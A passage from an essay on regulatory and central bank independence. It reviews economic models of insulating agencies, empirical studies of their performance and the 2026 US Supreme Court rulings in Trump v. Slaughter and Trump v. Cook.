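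The drawback of a long appointment is that voters cannot remove an incompetent appointee. In the example this does not hurt them, because a newcomer's greater ability, on average, only makes up for her lack of experience. In a simpler job where experience added nothing, they would lose 10 percentage points by keeping the weaker official. Eggertsson and Le Borgne accordingly find that delegation becomes more desirable as the task becomes more complex. In their model, society benefits whenever a politician delegates, but politicians delegate too little. They keep some tasks that society would benefit from having delegated, especially if holding office brings large private benefits.

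### Damping the swings between governments

None of these arguments supports giving some influence to an appointed official who knows no more than the politicians, works no harder and has unusual opinions. Stephenson (2008) argues in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy* that voters can still gain from doing so, contrary to the conventional view that they should want politicians to control such an official as much as possible.

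Stephenson measures policy by its distance from what the median voter wants, meaning the voter with as many voters to the left as to the right. One party's presidents are usually to the left of this voter and the other party's to the right. Even if their positions average out to the median voter's, policy is still wrong under each of them. Stephenson compares them to an archer who misses by ten inches, half the time to the left and half to the right. A second archer who always misses by two inches to the right is biased but much more accurate.

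A simplified version of his model shows how much influence the agency should have. Put the median voter at zero and the agency at a distance B. The politician in office has position x, which averages zero and has variance v. If the agency's weight in the decision is a, policy will be:

aB + (1 − a)x

If the voter's loss is the square of the distance between policy and zero, the expected loss is:

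a²B² + (1 − a)²v

Differentiating with respect to a and setting the result to zero gives the best weight:

a = v / (v + B²)

On a scale from zero to one, the level of independence that is best for voters is above zero if politicians ever differ from the median voter, and below one if the agency ever does too.

| Variance of politicians' positions (v) | Agency's distance (B) | Best weight for the agency (a) | Loss at that weight | Loss if politicians decide alone | Loss if the agency decides alone |
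|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 |

In the first row, suppose the parties are at −2 and 2 and the agency is also at 2. With equal weights, policy is 0 when the party at −2 governs, which is what the median voter wants, and 2 when the other party governs, as it would be without the agency. The voter's whole gain comes from restraining the party at −2. That party will regard the agency as its opponent, and it will be right, even though the arrangement serves the median voter.

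The gain may be modest. In one of Stephenson's examples, the median voter wants a pollution limit of 0.10 parts per million, the environmental agency wants 0.02, and the president may want anything from 0.03 to 0.17. If the president fully controls the agency, policy ends up an average of 0.035 parts per million from the voter's choice. If insulation lets the president move the agency only three-quarters of the way to the president's position, that average distance falls by about 14%.

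Political control becomes more valuable if voters are likely to change their minds, because politicians respond to those changes and the agency does not. If the voter's position shifts with a variance of 4 after the agency is designed, the best weight in the first row falls from a half to a third. The same applies if new circumstances call for a different policy.

The formula takes B as given. Governments often appoint regulators who agree with them, and the next government inherits the appointee. If the appointee shares a past government's position, B² will on average equal v, so the inherited regulator should have a weight of about a half. The regulator does not restrain the government that appointed it, because the two agree. On this account, the Competition and Markets Authority's chair would become more useful to the median voter after a change of government, which is also when ministers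 would most like to replace him.

Stephenson's result depends on politicians being right on average. Suppose they lean 1 unit towards the industry, with v still at 4, so the loss under politicians alone is 5. With the best weights, an agency that leaned 2 units the other way would reduce the loss to about 1.2, while one that leaned 2 units towards the industry would reduce it only to 3.2.

Voters gain only if they also care about policy at each moment. If only the average over many years mattered to them, the swings would cancel out and full political control would be best. A president who has to fight an insulated agency may also have less time for other work that voters value. Stephenson finds that this can push the best arrangement towards either full presidential control or full independence, since neither leaves anything to fight over.

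Stephenson cites two kinds of evidence that the best degree of insulation is more than trivial: research placing American presidents well to the left or right of the median voter, and a survey of experts who judged most agencies fairly moderate. He does not claim it is conclusive. It supports some insulation but does not show whether American agencies already have too much.

### A few costly errors or many cheap ones?

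To find the best degree of independence, Gilbert considers how often judges depart from the law and how much harm each departure does. He argues that, under plausible conditions, independent judges depart from the law less often, but each departure does society more harm because these judges' views are further from those of a representative citizen.

Suppose an independent judge departs from the law in 10% of cases and does 6 units of harm each time, while a dependent judge departs from it in 30% of cases and does 1.5 units of harm each time. The expected harm per case is 0.60 for the independent judge and 0.45 for the dependent one, so society should prefer the dependent judge. But if every departure also does 1 unit of harm to people's ability to rely on the law, the figures become 0.70 and 0.75, and society should prefer the independent judge. People who agree about how judges behave can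 therefore disagree about independence because they give different weight to being able to rely on the law.

Gilbert's approach also qualifies the argument about minorities. Even if independent judges protect minority rights better, society may prefer dependent judges if the independent ones do enough harm in other cases. He suggests that the same reasoning extends to administrative agencies. It is harder to apply to a regulator with a vague mandate, because there may be no agreed legal answer to compare its decisions with.

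### Who should settle questions of value?

All these comparisons judge institutions by their results. The democratic objection to independent regulators is that some decisions are not theirs to make, however good the results. Suppose a solvent used in factories causes two cancer deaths a year, and replacing it would cost £30 million a year. Toxicologists can estimate the deaths and economists the cost, but neither toxicology nor economics can establish whether preventing two deaths is worth £30 million. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about that, so more research would not settle it.

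If a regulator decides anyway, that person's values count for more than those of millions of other citizens, who cannot vote the regulator out. A citizen who loses an election at least had an equal vote and can try to win the next one. An opponent of the proposed US Constitution, writing as Brutus, made a similar complaint in 1788 about giving power to judges who were independent of both the people and their representatives. In a passage Gilbert quotes, he warned that "no way is left to controul them". American lawyers also make the constitutional argument that, for the sake of accountability, the president must be able to control officials who exercise executive power.

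Stephenson shows that an insulated agency can bring policy closer to what the median voter wants, but this does not resolve the objection, because citizens may also care about having a say. Experts' values can also influence policy through choices that look technical, such as how much weight to give a death thirty years from now or how cautious to be when studies conflict.

The models that favour insulation support part of the objection. Maskin and Tirole treat questions of basic values as familiar to voters, which weakens the case for giving those questions to an official voters cannot remove. Eggertsson and Le Borgne assume that everyone has the same aims, and they note that other scholars would take an issue out of everyday politics only if people broadly agree on long-term goals. People may broadly agree that inflation should be low and stable, but they probably don't agree on how many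 deaths from a useful solvent are acceptable.

One reply is to give the regulator a narrow mandate. The legislature could decide that factories must replace a solvent whenever this costs less than £10 million per death prevented, and leave the regulator to estimate the deaths and the cost. At £15 million per death prevented, factories could keep using the solvent in the example. The legislature would then have made the value judgement, and voters who dislike it would know whom to vote against. But legislators often avoid naming such a figure because they disagree about it or fear bad publicity. If the law only requires the regulator to prevent "unreasonable" risks, the regulator has to make the value judgement.

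Requiring the regulator to give reasons helps with the value judgements that remain. A regulator that must publish the weight it gives to future deaths cannot easily present that weight as a scientific finding, and courts, journalists and opposition parties can challenge it. This makes the regulator more accountable, but a citizen who is told clearly and honestly why the solvent will stay in use may still reject the values behind the decision, and the explanation gives them no power to change it.

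A legislative override gives elected representatives that power. If they can reverse the regulator's decisions by an open vote, the regulator decides only for as long as they allow it. An override that is too easy to use would bring back the pandering that insulation was meant to prevent, since legislators could reverse any unpopular decision before its benefits appeared. The hard-to-use override that Lohmann described for central banks would suit this problem too, perhaps with a three-month wait before parliament could vote.

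How well this answers the objection depends on whether legislators can use the power. A British government with a secure majority can, so if it leaves a regulator's decision in place, that is some evidence that it accepts the decision. In the United States, where the House, the Senate and the president can normally each block a reversal, a regulator can keep a policy that most legislators oppose. An American regulator therefore needs a narrower mandate than a British one if elected representatives are to keep the same control over questions of value.

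## Do independent regulators perform better?

The models predict which regulators governments will insulate, and what will happen when they do. Researchers have better evidence on the first prediction than the second, partly because it is easier to code a statute for independence than to judge whether a regulator has made good decisions.

### Where governments grant independence

If governments insulate regulators to reassure investors, utility regulators should be the most independent, since utilities' investments are the hardest to withdraw. If governments do so to bind their successors, regulators should be more independent where power often changes hands. Gilardi tested both predictions on the formal independence scores of the 106 West European regulators in his dataset. He measured political uncertainty by "replacement risk", which multiplies how quickly governments fall by how much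 their party composition varies over seven years. It ranged from 0.03 in Austria to 0.57 in France. He measured veto players by averaging three existing indices.

The table shows what his simplest regression implies, holding everything else equal. Social regulators here are those for medicines, food safety and the environment.

| Comparison | Difference in formal independence (scale from 0 to 1) |
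|---|---|
| Telecoms and electricity regulators, compared with social regulators | +0.32 |
| Financial and competition regulators, compared with social regulators | +0.22 |
| Replacement risk of 0.39, compared with 0.03 | +0.25 |
| Replacement risk of 0.57, compared with 0.39 | −0.06 |
| Most veto players, compared with fewest | −0.20 |

The differences between sectors fit the credibility argument well. The replacement-risk figures fit de Figueiredo's argument that parties insulate policy less when they expect to return to office quickly. However, the fall in independence at high risk is small, and it becomes unstable when Gilardi relies on either of two veto-player indices alone. He also had to use average replacement risk for 1960–2000, which does not measure how threatened a government felt when it wrote a particular statute.

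Because some countries left regulation to a ministry and so scored zero, Gilardi also tried a model that separates the decision to create an agency from the decision about how independent to make it. Replacement risk and veto players helped predict whether an agency existed, but not how independent it was. He distrusts this model because it works poorly when nearly the same variables explain both decisions. Still, political uncertainty may mainly affect whether a country has a separate regulator at all.

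The result for veto players supports Levy and Spiller's view that veto players can substitute for an independent regulator. Gilardi found the opposite pattern for central banks in the same countries, which were more independent where there were more veto players and less independent where replacement risk was higher. Both relationships faded as differences between countries shrank after the Maastricht Treaty made central bank independence a condition of joining the euro.

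This is awkward for the theory, because its reasons for insulating both kinds of body are much the same. Gilardi suggests that countries with many veto players may happen to be those whose citizens most dislike inflation. He also suggests, following Mark Hallerberg, that politicians in federal systems and coalitions may have less control over the economy to begin with, and so give up less by delegating monetary policy. The central bank results rest on at most 17 observations, one per country. On regulators, Gilardi cites work on Latin America that found countries with many veto players were more likely to create independent agencies. The idea that veto players replace independent regulators therefore has decent support in Western Europe but may not apply elsewhere.

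Some governments probably did not weigh these considerations at all. Gilardi found in earlier work that countries' decisions to create agencies influenced one another, so part of the spread was copying. That weakens the models as explanations, but it could help researchers measure the effects of independence, because a government that copies its neighbour has not necessarily chosen a design to suit its own circumstances.

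### Rating the work of competition authorities

Koop and Hanretty's *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* is the most direct test of whether independence improves regulators' work. It covers competition authorities in 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014, with 315 annual observations. Koop and Hanretty measured quality using star ratings from the *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication, rather than outcomes such as prices, which depend on much more than the regulator. The ratings combine a survey of people who deal with the authorities, mostly lawyers and economists, with the judgement of the publication's staff. An authority earns more stars for vigorous enforcement, good economic analysis and success in court, among other things.

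Koop and Hanretty then estimated how the chance of a given rating changed with an authority's formal independence, allowing for its staff numbers, powers and experience, and for the general effectiveness of the country's government. They estimated that an authority with average independence, and average in other respects, had a 20% chance of at least four stars. Raising its independence to the level of the top fifth increased that chance to just over 40%. The estimated improvement from adding 100 staff was smaller, even though this would more than double the authority's size in half of the observations.

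Formal accountability to politicians did not help. Moving an authority to the top fifth for accountability lowered its chance of four stars to 11.6%, though this effect was not significant in every version of the model. Koop and Hanretty also could not confirm that independence works better when combined with accountability. Their measure of accountability covers duties such as sending ministers an annual plan, a budget and an activity report, but not reasons for individual decisions, review by courts or public scrutiny. The result is therefore evidence against relying on routine paperwork, but has little bearing on the case for making regulators explain their value judgements.

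The ratings have weaknesses. Only about one in seven of the experts the publication identified replied to its survey, and competition lawyers may admire independence for its own sake. The ratings also hardly change from year to year (the average correlation is 0.958), so ten years of data on an authority provide little more information than one. The study is in effect a comparison of a few dozen authorities, and some of them fit the pattern badly. Germany's Federal Cartel Office had one of the lowest independence scores and rose from four stars to five. Mexico's authority had the highest independence score after a reform in 2013 but received three stars. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority scored slightly below average for independence and received four stars.

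### Investment and inflation

Studies of outcomes don't capture experts' judgement of how well a regulator works, but they measure something closer to what the public wants from regulation. The credibility argument predicts that independent regulators will attract more investment in utilities. *The Impact of Regulatory Governance and Privatization on Electricity Industry Generation Capacity in Developing Economies* (2006), by John Cubbin and Jon Stern, followed 28 developing countries from 1980 to 2001. Countries had more generating capacity per person when they had a regulatory law and better regulatory governance, and the benefit kept growing for more than ten years. This delay is consistent with investors waiting to see whether a government respects its regulator. But the measure of governance included the regulator's funding and its freedom from civil-service pay scales as well as its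 separation from the ministry, so independence alone may not explain the result.

Carlo Cambini and Laura Rondi found that European utilities also invested more when an independent agency regulated them. In related work with Bernardo Bortolotti and Yossi Spiegel, they found that firms under independent regulators borrowed more. This may be because lenders trust the regulator, or it may be a tactic by the firms, since a regulator may hesitate to cut the prices of a company deep in debt.

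Koop and Hanretty list other studies linking independent regulators to wider telephone coverage, lower charges for connecting to rival networks and more stable banks. But they point out that many countries created their regulators when they opened markets to competition. A new telephone company might have built its network because it was now allowed to, whoever regulated it. The evidence on outcomes is also less favourable for competition authorities than the star ratings suggest. In the European Union, their formal independence had no significant relationship with foreign investment or consumer prices, although both depend on so much else that a modest benefit could easily go undetected.

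Central banks should provide the clearest evidence, since every country measures inflation. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers's *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Average inflation was about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least. Growth and unemployment showed no such pattern, so low inflation seemed to have no economic downside, whereas in Rogoff's model it comes with less stable output.

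Ennser-Jedenastik's *Credibility vs. Control* describes later results on central bank independence and inflation as quite mixed, and stronger for OECD members than for developing countries. Gilardi reports that Philip Keefer and David Stasavage found independence reduced inflation only where checks and balances were relatively strong, as research on veto players would predict. A country that copied the charter of Germany's central bank would therefore not necessarily get inflation as low as Germany's.

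### Do good regulators need good governments?

The main obstacle in all these comparisons is that a government willing to respect an agency may also be more willing to make it independent. Suppose half of all governments are patient and would treat investors fairly with or without an independent regulator, while the other half are impatient and would not. Suppose also that investment in water is £10 billion a year under a patient government and £6 billion under an impatient one, whether or not the regulator is independent. If patient governments are more likely to create independent regulators, average investment will be higher where regulators are independent, even though independence has no effect on it.

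If 80% of patient governments create an independent regulator and only 20% of impatient ones do, average investment is £9.2 billion in countries with such a regulator and £6.8 billion in countries without one. Someone who simply compared these averages would attribute the £2.4 billion difference to the regulators, even though they had no effect on investment.

The bias can also make independence look less effective than it is. Governments with poor reputations have the most to gain from reassuring investors, so perhaps 80% of the impatient ones would create an independent regulator and only 20% of the patient ones. Then, if independence raised investment by £2.4 billion, average investment would be £9.2 billion both for governments with an independent regulator and for those without, and independence would appear to have no effect.

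Gilardi's results suggest the second kind of bias for European regulators, because independence was greatest in the sectors and countries where a government's promise most needed support. The first kind is a bigger concern for Koop and Hanretty's study, because they found that effective governments tend to have better-rated competition authorities. They control for government effectiveness, but a general score may miss a government's specific willingness to leave an agency alone. Their model also gives each country its own baseline, but it assumes that this baseline is unrelated to the authority's independence, which is the assumption in question. They found no sign that poor ratings led governments to impose more accountability, but that test does not cover independence.

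One way to reduce the problem is to compare the same country before and after a reform, which removes the influence of anything about the country that stays constant. Koop and Hanretty's data include six authorities whose independence score changed by roughly half a point or more. (Most scores lie between −1.5 and 2.)

| Authority and year of change | Change in independence score | Rating just before and just after |
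|---|---|---|
| Greece, 2012 | +1.17 | 2.5, then 3 |
| Portugal, 2014 | +0.82 | 3, then 3 |
| Mexico, 2013 | +0.70 | 2.5, then 3 |
| Spain, 2013 | +0.67 | 4, then 4 |
| Netherlands, 2013 | +0.48 | 4, then 3.5 |
| Poland, 2007 | −1.96 | 3, then 2.5 |

Three ratings moved in the same direction as independence, two did not change and one moved in the opposite direction. This slightly favours independence, but six cases are too few to show much. Spain and the Netherlands also merged their competition authorities with other regulators in the same year, and a government that strengthens an agency's independence may also have increased its support for the agency in other ways.

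Researchers can measure the effect of independence more reliably when someone other than the government decides on the reform. The Maastricht Treaty, for example, obliged governments to insulate central banks that some of them would have preferred to control, although joining the euro also committed them to low inflation in other ways. A court ruling on removal protection, such as the US Supreme Court's in June 2026, is also useful because its timing does not depend on an agency's performance. A convincing study would still need comparable agencies that the ruling did not affect, and would have to account for changes in behaviour that began earlier, when the president started dismissing commissioners.

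Random assignment would solve the problem, but no one decides at random which countries insulate their regulators. The nearest equivalent is an experiment with private environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### What happened when Nixon leaned on the Fed

Another approach is to study political pressure itself rather than the law. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, used archives to record the personal contacts between American presidents and officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 1933 to 2016. Not every contact involves pressure, since a president may also call the Fed's chair about a banking crisis, so Drechsel relied on a well-documented case. In 1971 Richard Nixon pressed the chair, Arthur Burns, to ease monetary policy. Nixon met Fed officials 34 times that year, according to Maryland Today's *UMD Study Presidential Pressure on Fed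 Boosts Inflation Down the Road*.

Drechsel used this episode to identify similar pressure in a statistical model of how contacts, interest rates, prices and output move together. Pressure to ease policy raised prices strongly and persistently but did not increase real economic activity. It also affected people's inflation expectations more than an ordinary interest rate cut did. This is close to what the credibility model predicts when people can see that politicians are behind a cut.

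The effects are large. An earlier version of Drechsel's *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* found that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, sustained for six months, raised the price level by more than 8%. In a version of the model that does not rely on the Nixon episode, which Drechsel describes in a ProMarket column, ten extra contacts in one quarter lowered interest rates by about one percentage point after a few quarters and raised the price level by 5% after four years.

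The method assumes part of this result. Handlan (2024), in *Discussion*, a set of slides on the earlier version, notes that the model identifies pressure partly by requiring contacts and inflation to rise while interest rates fall. It therefore assumes the direction of the effect on prices, at least at first. The size and duration of that effect, and the lack of any gain in output, are more informative. Handlan also points to the many other shocks of the 1970s, which are hard to separate from Nixon's influence.

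Even so, this design follows one central bank through periods of more and less pressure, which avoids the problem of comparing governments that respect central banks with governments that don't. It also shows the limits of formal protection, since Nixon influenced interest rates without changing the Fed's statute or dismissing Burns.

### Does the law bind politicians?

Regulators can come under similar pressure. In December 2006 the Portuguese government capped the 2007 rise in electricity network charges at 6%, after ERSE, the energy regulator, had proposed up to 16%. ERSE's head, Jorge Vasconcelos, resigned in protest. According to Ennser-Jedenastik, the government dismissed him immediately so that he could not appear before a parliamentary committee, and two weeks later replaced him with a former junior minister from earlier Socialist governments. Shares in the country's main electricity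 company rose by 2.4%, although the credibility argument implies they should have fallen. Investors may have hoped for an easier regulator, but a single share-price movement is not enough to confirm that.

Larger studies disagree about how much the law achieves. In *De facto independence after delegation*, Maggetti (2007) took the 16 agencies he had scored for actual independence and used fuzzy-set analysis to find which combinations of conditions regularly occurred with it. High formal independence led to high actual independence only when the agency was long established and the country had many veto players. Other combinations also led to actual independence. If he is right, governments should not expect a strong statute to protect a new regulator straight away.

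Hanretty and Koop (2013), in *Shall the law set them free?*, were more optimistic. They inferred actual independence from how often agencies replaced their chief executives, and especially from whether they did so after a change of government. In 87 West European agencies, formal independence made such departures less likely, although the rule of law and the number of veto players also mattered. Their sample is much larger than Maggetti's, but their measure is narrower and would count a chief executive who stayed in office by obeying ministers as independent.

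Ennser-Jedenastik studied how party ties affected the removal of about 300 heads of 100 agencies in 16 countries between 2000 and 2013. In an agency of average formal independence, a head with links to an opposition party faced 3.8 times a non-partisan head's risk of removal after one year in office, 2.3 times after two years and 1.7 times after three. After about four and a half years, the difference was no longer detectable. In highly independent agencies, heads with opposition links did not face this higher risk, which suggests that the law protected them. However, the numbers are small, and the result after two years applies to only 25 people with opposition ties.

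### Appointing allies instead of giving orders

A government that cannot dismiss a regulator or give it instructions has more reason to care about whom it appoints. In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) studied 684 appointments to 92 agencies in 16 countries between 1996 and 2013. He searched biographies, official documents and press reports for ties to a governing party, such as having stood for election or worked for a minister. He found such ties for 14% of appointees in the least independent fifth of agencies and 35% in the most independent fifth.

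The gap remained after controls for the agency's size and age, the type of post and the country. With other factors held at typical values, the chance that an appointee was a government ally rose from 3% at the bottom of the independence scale to 26–28% at the top. The odds were nearly three times as high for chief executives as for other senior posts, as one would expect if governments want allies in the posts with the most influence over policy.

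Reverse causation is possible here too. A country where parties routinely fill public posts may need stronger legal protection to convince investors, so partisan appointments could lead to formal independence. Ennser-Jedenastik responds that the relationship also appears among agencies within the same country. That addresses differences in patronage between countries, but politicians may still give legal protection to the agencies they care about most and fill those same agencies with allies.

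The evidence that governments use appointments to make up for lost control is also weaker for agency heads alone than for agencies' senior ranks as a whole. In his earlier study, government allies made up 20% of the heads of agencies with low independence, 29% in the middle group and 23% in the most independent group, with no clear trend. The two results may be compatible, because the later study adjusts for differences between countries and includes deputies and board members, while the earlier figures do not.

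Party ties do not prove that an appointee takes orders. Even in the most independent fifth of agencies, about two-thirds of appointees had no known link to a governing party, though some links will have gone undetected. A minister can also keep giving instructions to a dependent regulator, whereas an ally appointed to a secure six-year term can change her mind and may still be in office after the minister leaves.

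Together, Ennser-Jedenastik's two studies suggest that legal protection makes a regulator independent of the next government more reliably than of the one that appoints it. This suits a government that wants to protect its policies from its successors. It offers less reassurance to an investor who fears that the present government will break its own promises, because a regulator friendly to that government may not resist.

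Changing who makes the appointment might help, but these data cannot show whether it would, because Ennser-Jedenastik's index combines who appoints the regulator with the length of the term and the protection against dismissal. Long, secure terms could give politicians more reason to appoint an ally, while letting parliament choose could make that harder, and a single score would not separate the two effects.

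## How much independence can the law guarantee?

Statutes seem to protect regulators best from governments that did not appoint them, but a legislature can grant that protection only if higher law allows it. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026 that Congress may not shield the heads of most regulators from dismissal by the president. European Union law, by contrast, requires governments to shield certain regulators.

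### The exception of 1935

The US Constitution gives the president the executive power and describes how he appoints officials with the Senate's consent. It mentions no way of removing them except impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent. It reasoned more broadly that a president must be able to remove anyone who carries out the laws on his behalf.

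The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, became the main exception. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and a 1914 law let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) recounts how Franklin Roosevelt asked William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner whom Herbert Hoover had appointed, to resign. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt fired him without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

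In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court unanimously sided with the estate. It said the FTC acted partly like a legislature, filling in the details of a general law, and partly like a court, judging charges against companies. In the Court's view, the FTC therefore exercised no executive power, so Congress could limit the president's power to remove its members. Congress later created dozens of commissions on the same pattern.

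According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, courts at first applied the 1935 decision broadly and later narrowed it. In 2020, for example, the Supreme Court refused to extend it to the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but left it in place for multi-member commissions.

Humphrey was hardly a neutral expert. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in his concurrence in *Slaughter*, notes that Humphrey seems to have owed the job to party loyalty and had close ties to lumber companies that the FTC had investigated. The law let a president choose an ally and then protected that ally from the next president.

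### Trump v. Slaughter

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic commissioners and two Republicans. He named a new chair on his first day, and the previous chair resigned a few weeks later, as is customary. In March he fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's Executor*.

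The Supreme Court ruled against her six to three and overruled the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives the whole executive power to the president, who cannot use it without help. Because his helpers are exercising his power, Roberts reasoned, they must answer to him, and they do so only if he can dismiss them at will. Roberts relied heavily on debates in 1789, when the first Congress set up the first government departments and, on his reading, accepted that the president already had this power of dismissal. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them for penalties that can reach billions of dollars, and Roberts considered all of this executive.

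He also argued that voters can hold the government responsible only if they know whom to blame. In his view, officials whom the president cannot remove are still subject to politics, and often become more obedient to Congress. Clear responsibility is an advantage of presidential control, but voters choose a president mainly for reasons other than regulation, as they choose governors in Besley and Coate's model, and can seldom punish him for one regulator's decision.

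Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution also values continuity and impartial administration, and leaves Congress and the president to balance these against responsiveness. She thought the 1789 debates were about whether the president could remove officials without the Senate's consent, and so did not settle whether Congress may require a good reason for removal. Congress had been passing laws with such requirements since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted them. She added that presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC, whose priorities changed visibly from one administration to the next. Roberts answered that a long-standing practice can still be unconstitutional.

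The dissent lists the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission among the agencies that have probably lost their protection. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump had also fired Democratic members of agencies that protect people from unsafe products and from discrimination at work. The same rule would apply to any new federal commission with similar powers, including one for AI developers.

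In *Slaughter*, Roberts left open whether Congress may protect judges of specialised tribunals outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, from dismissal. However, DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) notes that an appeals court had already allowed presidents to dismiss members of two bodies that mostly decide employment disputes. The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal from a former member of one of those bodies.

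Roberts also accepted that Congress may set up independent bodies to help with its own work, and he distinguished the power to investigate and inform from the power to sue. That could leave room for the insulated monitor that Maskin and Tirole proposed, if it reported to Congress and left enforcement to others. The Chemical Safety Board would be a good test, because its main task is to investigate chemical disasters, yet according to the dissent its independence may be at risk.

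### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, the Court decided by five votes to four that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, could keep her post while she challenged her dismissal. Fed governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 another official accused Cook of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed. She denied it. Trump announced her dismissal five days after the accusation became public. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111-year history.

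In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both the government's claim that the president alone decides what counts as cause and Cook's claim that only misconduct or poor performance in office, or ineligibility for the post, could qualify. Courts must ask how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the job, and whether it shows unfitness or merely gives the president a pretext to appoint someone he prefers. The Court decided the case on the narrow procedural ground that the president must explain the evidence and allow time for a reply before dismissing a governor, which he had not done. He may try again, and the courts have yet to decide whether the accusation, if true, would be sufficient cause.

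The majority then said that the protection is constitutional, for reasons that closely resemble the credibility argument. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless. Roberts wrote that Congress realised it would have to "tie its own hands" by giving the power to create money to someone else. The president could not remove most of the directors of the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816. Alexander Hamilton wanted private directors for the First Bank because even a suspicion of political manipulation would damage its credit. The Court concluded that the Fed continues this tradition.

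Investors in a power station and people who hold dollars have similar reasons to fear political interference, yet the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission probably loses its protection while the Fed keeps it, a distinction that rests on history. DLA Piper reads *Cook* as placing the Fed among bodies that exercise no executive power, but Sotomayor observed that the Fed can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, which is hard to reconcile with that reading. The majority's historical reasoning also drew strong objections. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, Justice Clarence Thomas would have found the Fed's protection unconstitutional too, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the Court should not have settled that question so early.

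### What is left when the president can dismiss the head?

The White House began increasing its control over independent agencies before the Court ruled. In February 2025, a month before the FTC dismissals, Trump issued Executive Order 14215. It requires these agencies to send important draft rules to the White House office that already reviewed those of ordinary departments. It also lets the president's budget office set performance standards for agency heads and adjust how the agencies spend their money. Agency staff must follow the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general. The order exempts the Fed's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks.

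A president who can dismiss commissioners at will can enforce such orders more easily, though dismissal still has drawbacks for him. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale of strictness, a president wants a rule at 4 and a commissioner wants it at 8. The president's loss is the square of the gap between the actual rule and 4, and a replacement would set the rule at 4. If the lawsuit and bad publicity from an illegal dismissal would mean a loss of 9 for him, the commissioner can hold the rule at 7, where his loss is also 9. If dismissal would mean a loss of only 1, she can hold it at 5. The remaining protections help her to the extent that they increase his loss from dismissing her or limit what her replacement could do.

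Fixed terms survive *Slaughter*, but they now guarantee little because the president can end one early. A new president must still either keep an inherited official or be seen to fire them. For decades, this gave some protection to members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. As Gorsuch notes, the commission's statute never contained a removal protection, yet its members were generally independent in practice.

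The rule that no more than three FTC commissioners may belong to one party has also lost most of its force. A president can dismiss commissioners from the other party and leave their seats empty, and by June 2026 the only commissioners left were two Republicans. The Senate can refuse to confirm replacements, but this does not bring back the dismissed commissioners. If too few members remain to make decisions, the agency stops working, which may suit a president who wants less regulation.

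A separate source of money gives a regulator little independence if the president controls the person who spends it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025, after Trump dismissed the director, the acting head told the Fed that the bureau would not take its next instalment.

Civil service rules protect the people who know the industry, which matters if, as Gailmard and Patty argue, experts acquire their knowledge only when their jobs are reasonably secure. But the rules cannot stop a new head from ignoring the experts' advice, and the protection is also at risk. Gorsuch cites a 2026 regulation that moves tens of thousands more posts into a category without the usual protection. The majority did not discuss whether its reasoning applies to ordinary officials, and the government's lawyer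 did not deny that its logic extends at least to lower-ranking officers.

Requiring agencies to give reasons and letting courts review them are probably the most valuable legal safeguards, because they apply to the decision and not to the person who makes it. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The president could fire the head of the responsible agency at will, but in 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously found the reasons for the cancellation inadequate and sent the matter back to the agency. An agency can still change its policy if it gives better reasons, so courts delay a determined president more often than they stop him.

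Judges also have much less power over inaction. *Slaughter* repeats that the executive decides which cases to pursue and how aggressively. An agency may therefore stop enforcing a rule that is still in force, and a company the president favours can avoid an investigation without any formal decision that a court could review.

Congress could reduce this discretion by writing more detailed laws, but its existing laws are hard to change. In the electricity example, delegation was worthwhile only when the regulator's aims were close to the government's. *Slaughter* can widen the gap between an agency's aims and those of the Congress that gave it power, because the president now controls the agency and may have different aims. Gorsuch points out that because the president can veto any attempt to take the power back, Congress may need two-thirds of each chamber to recover what it gave away by a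 simple majority. He would like the courts to limit such broad grants of power instead.

### Complete independence in Europe

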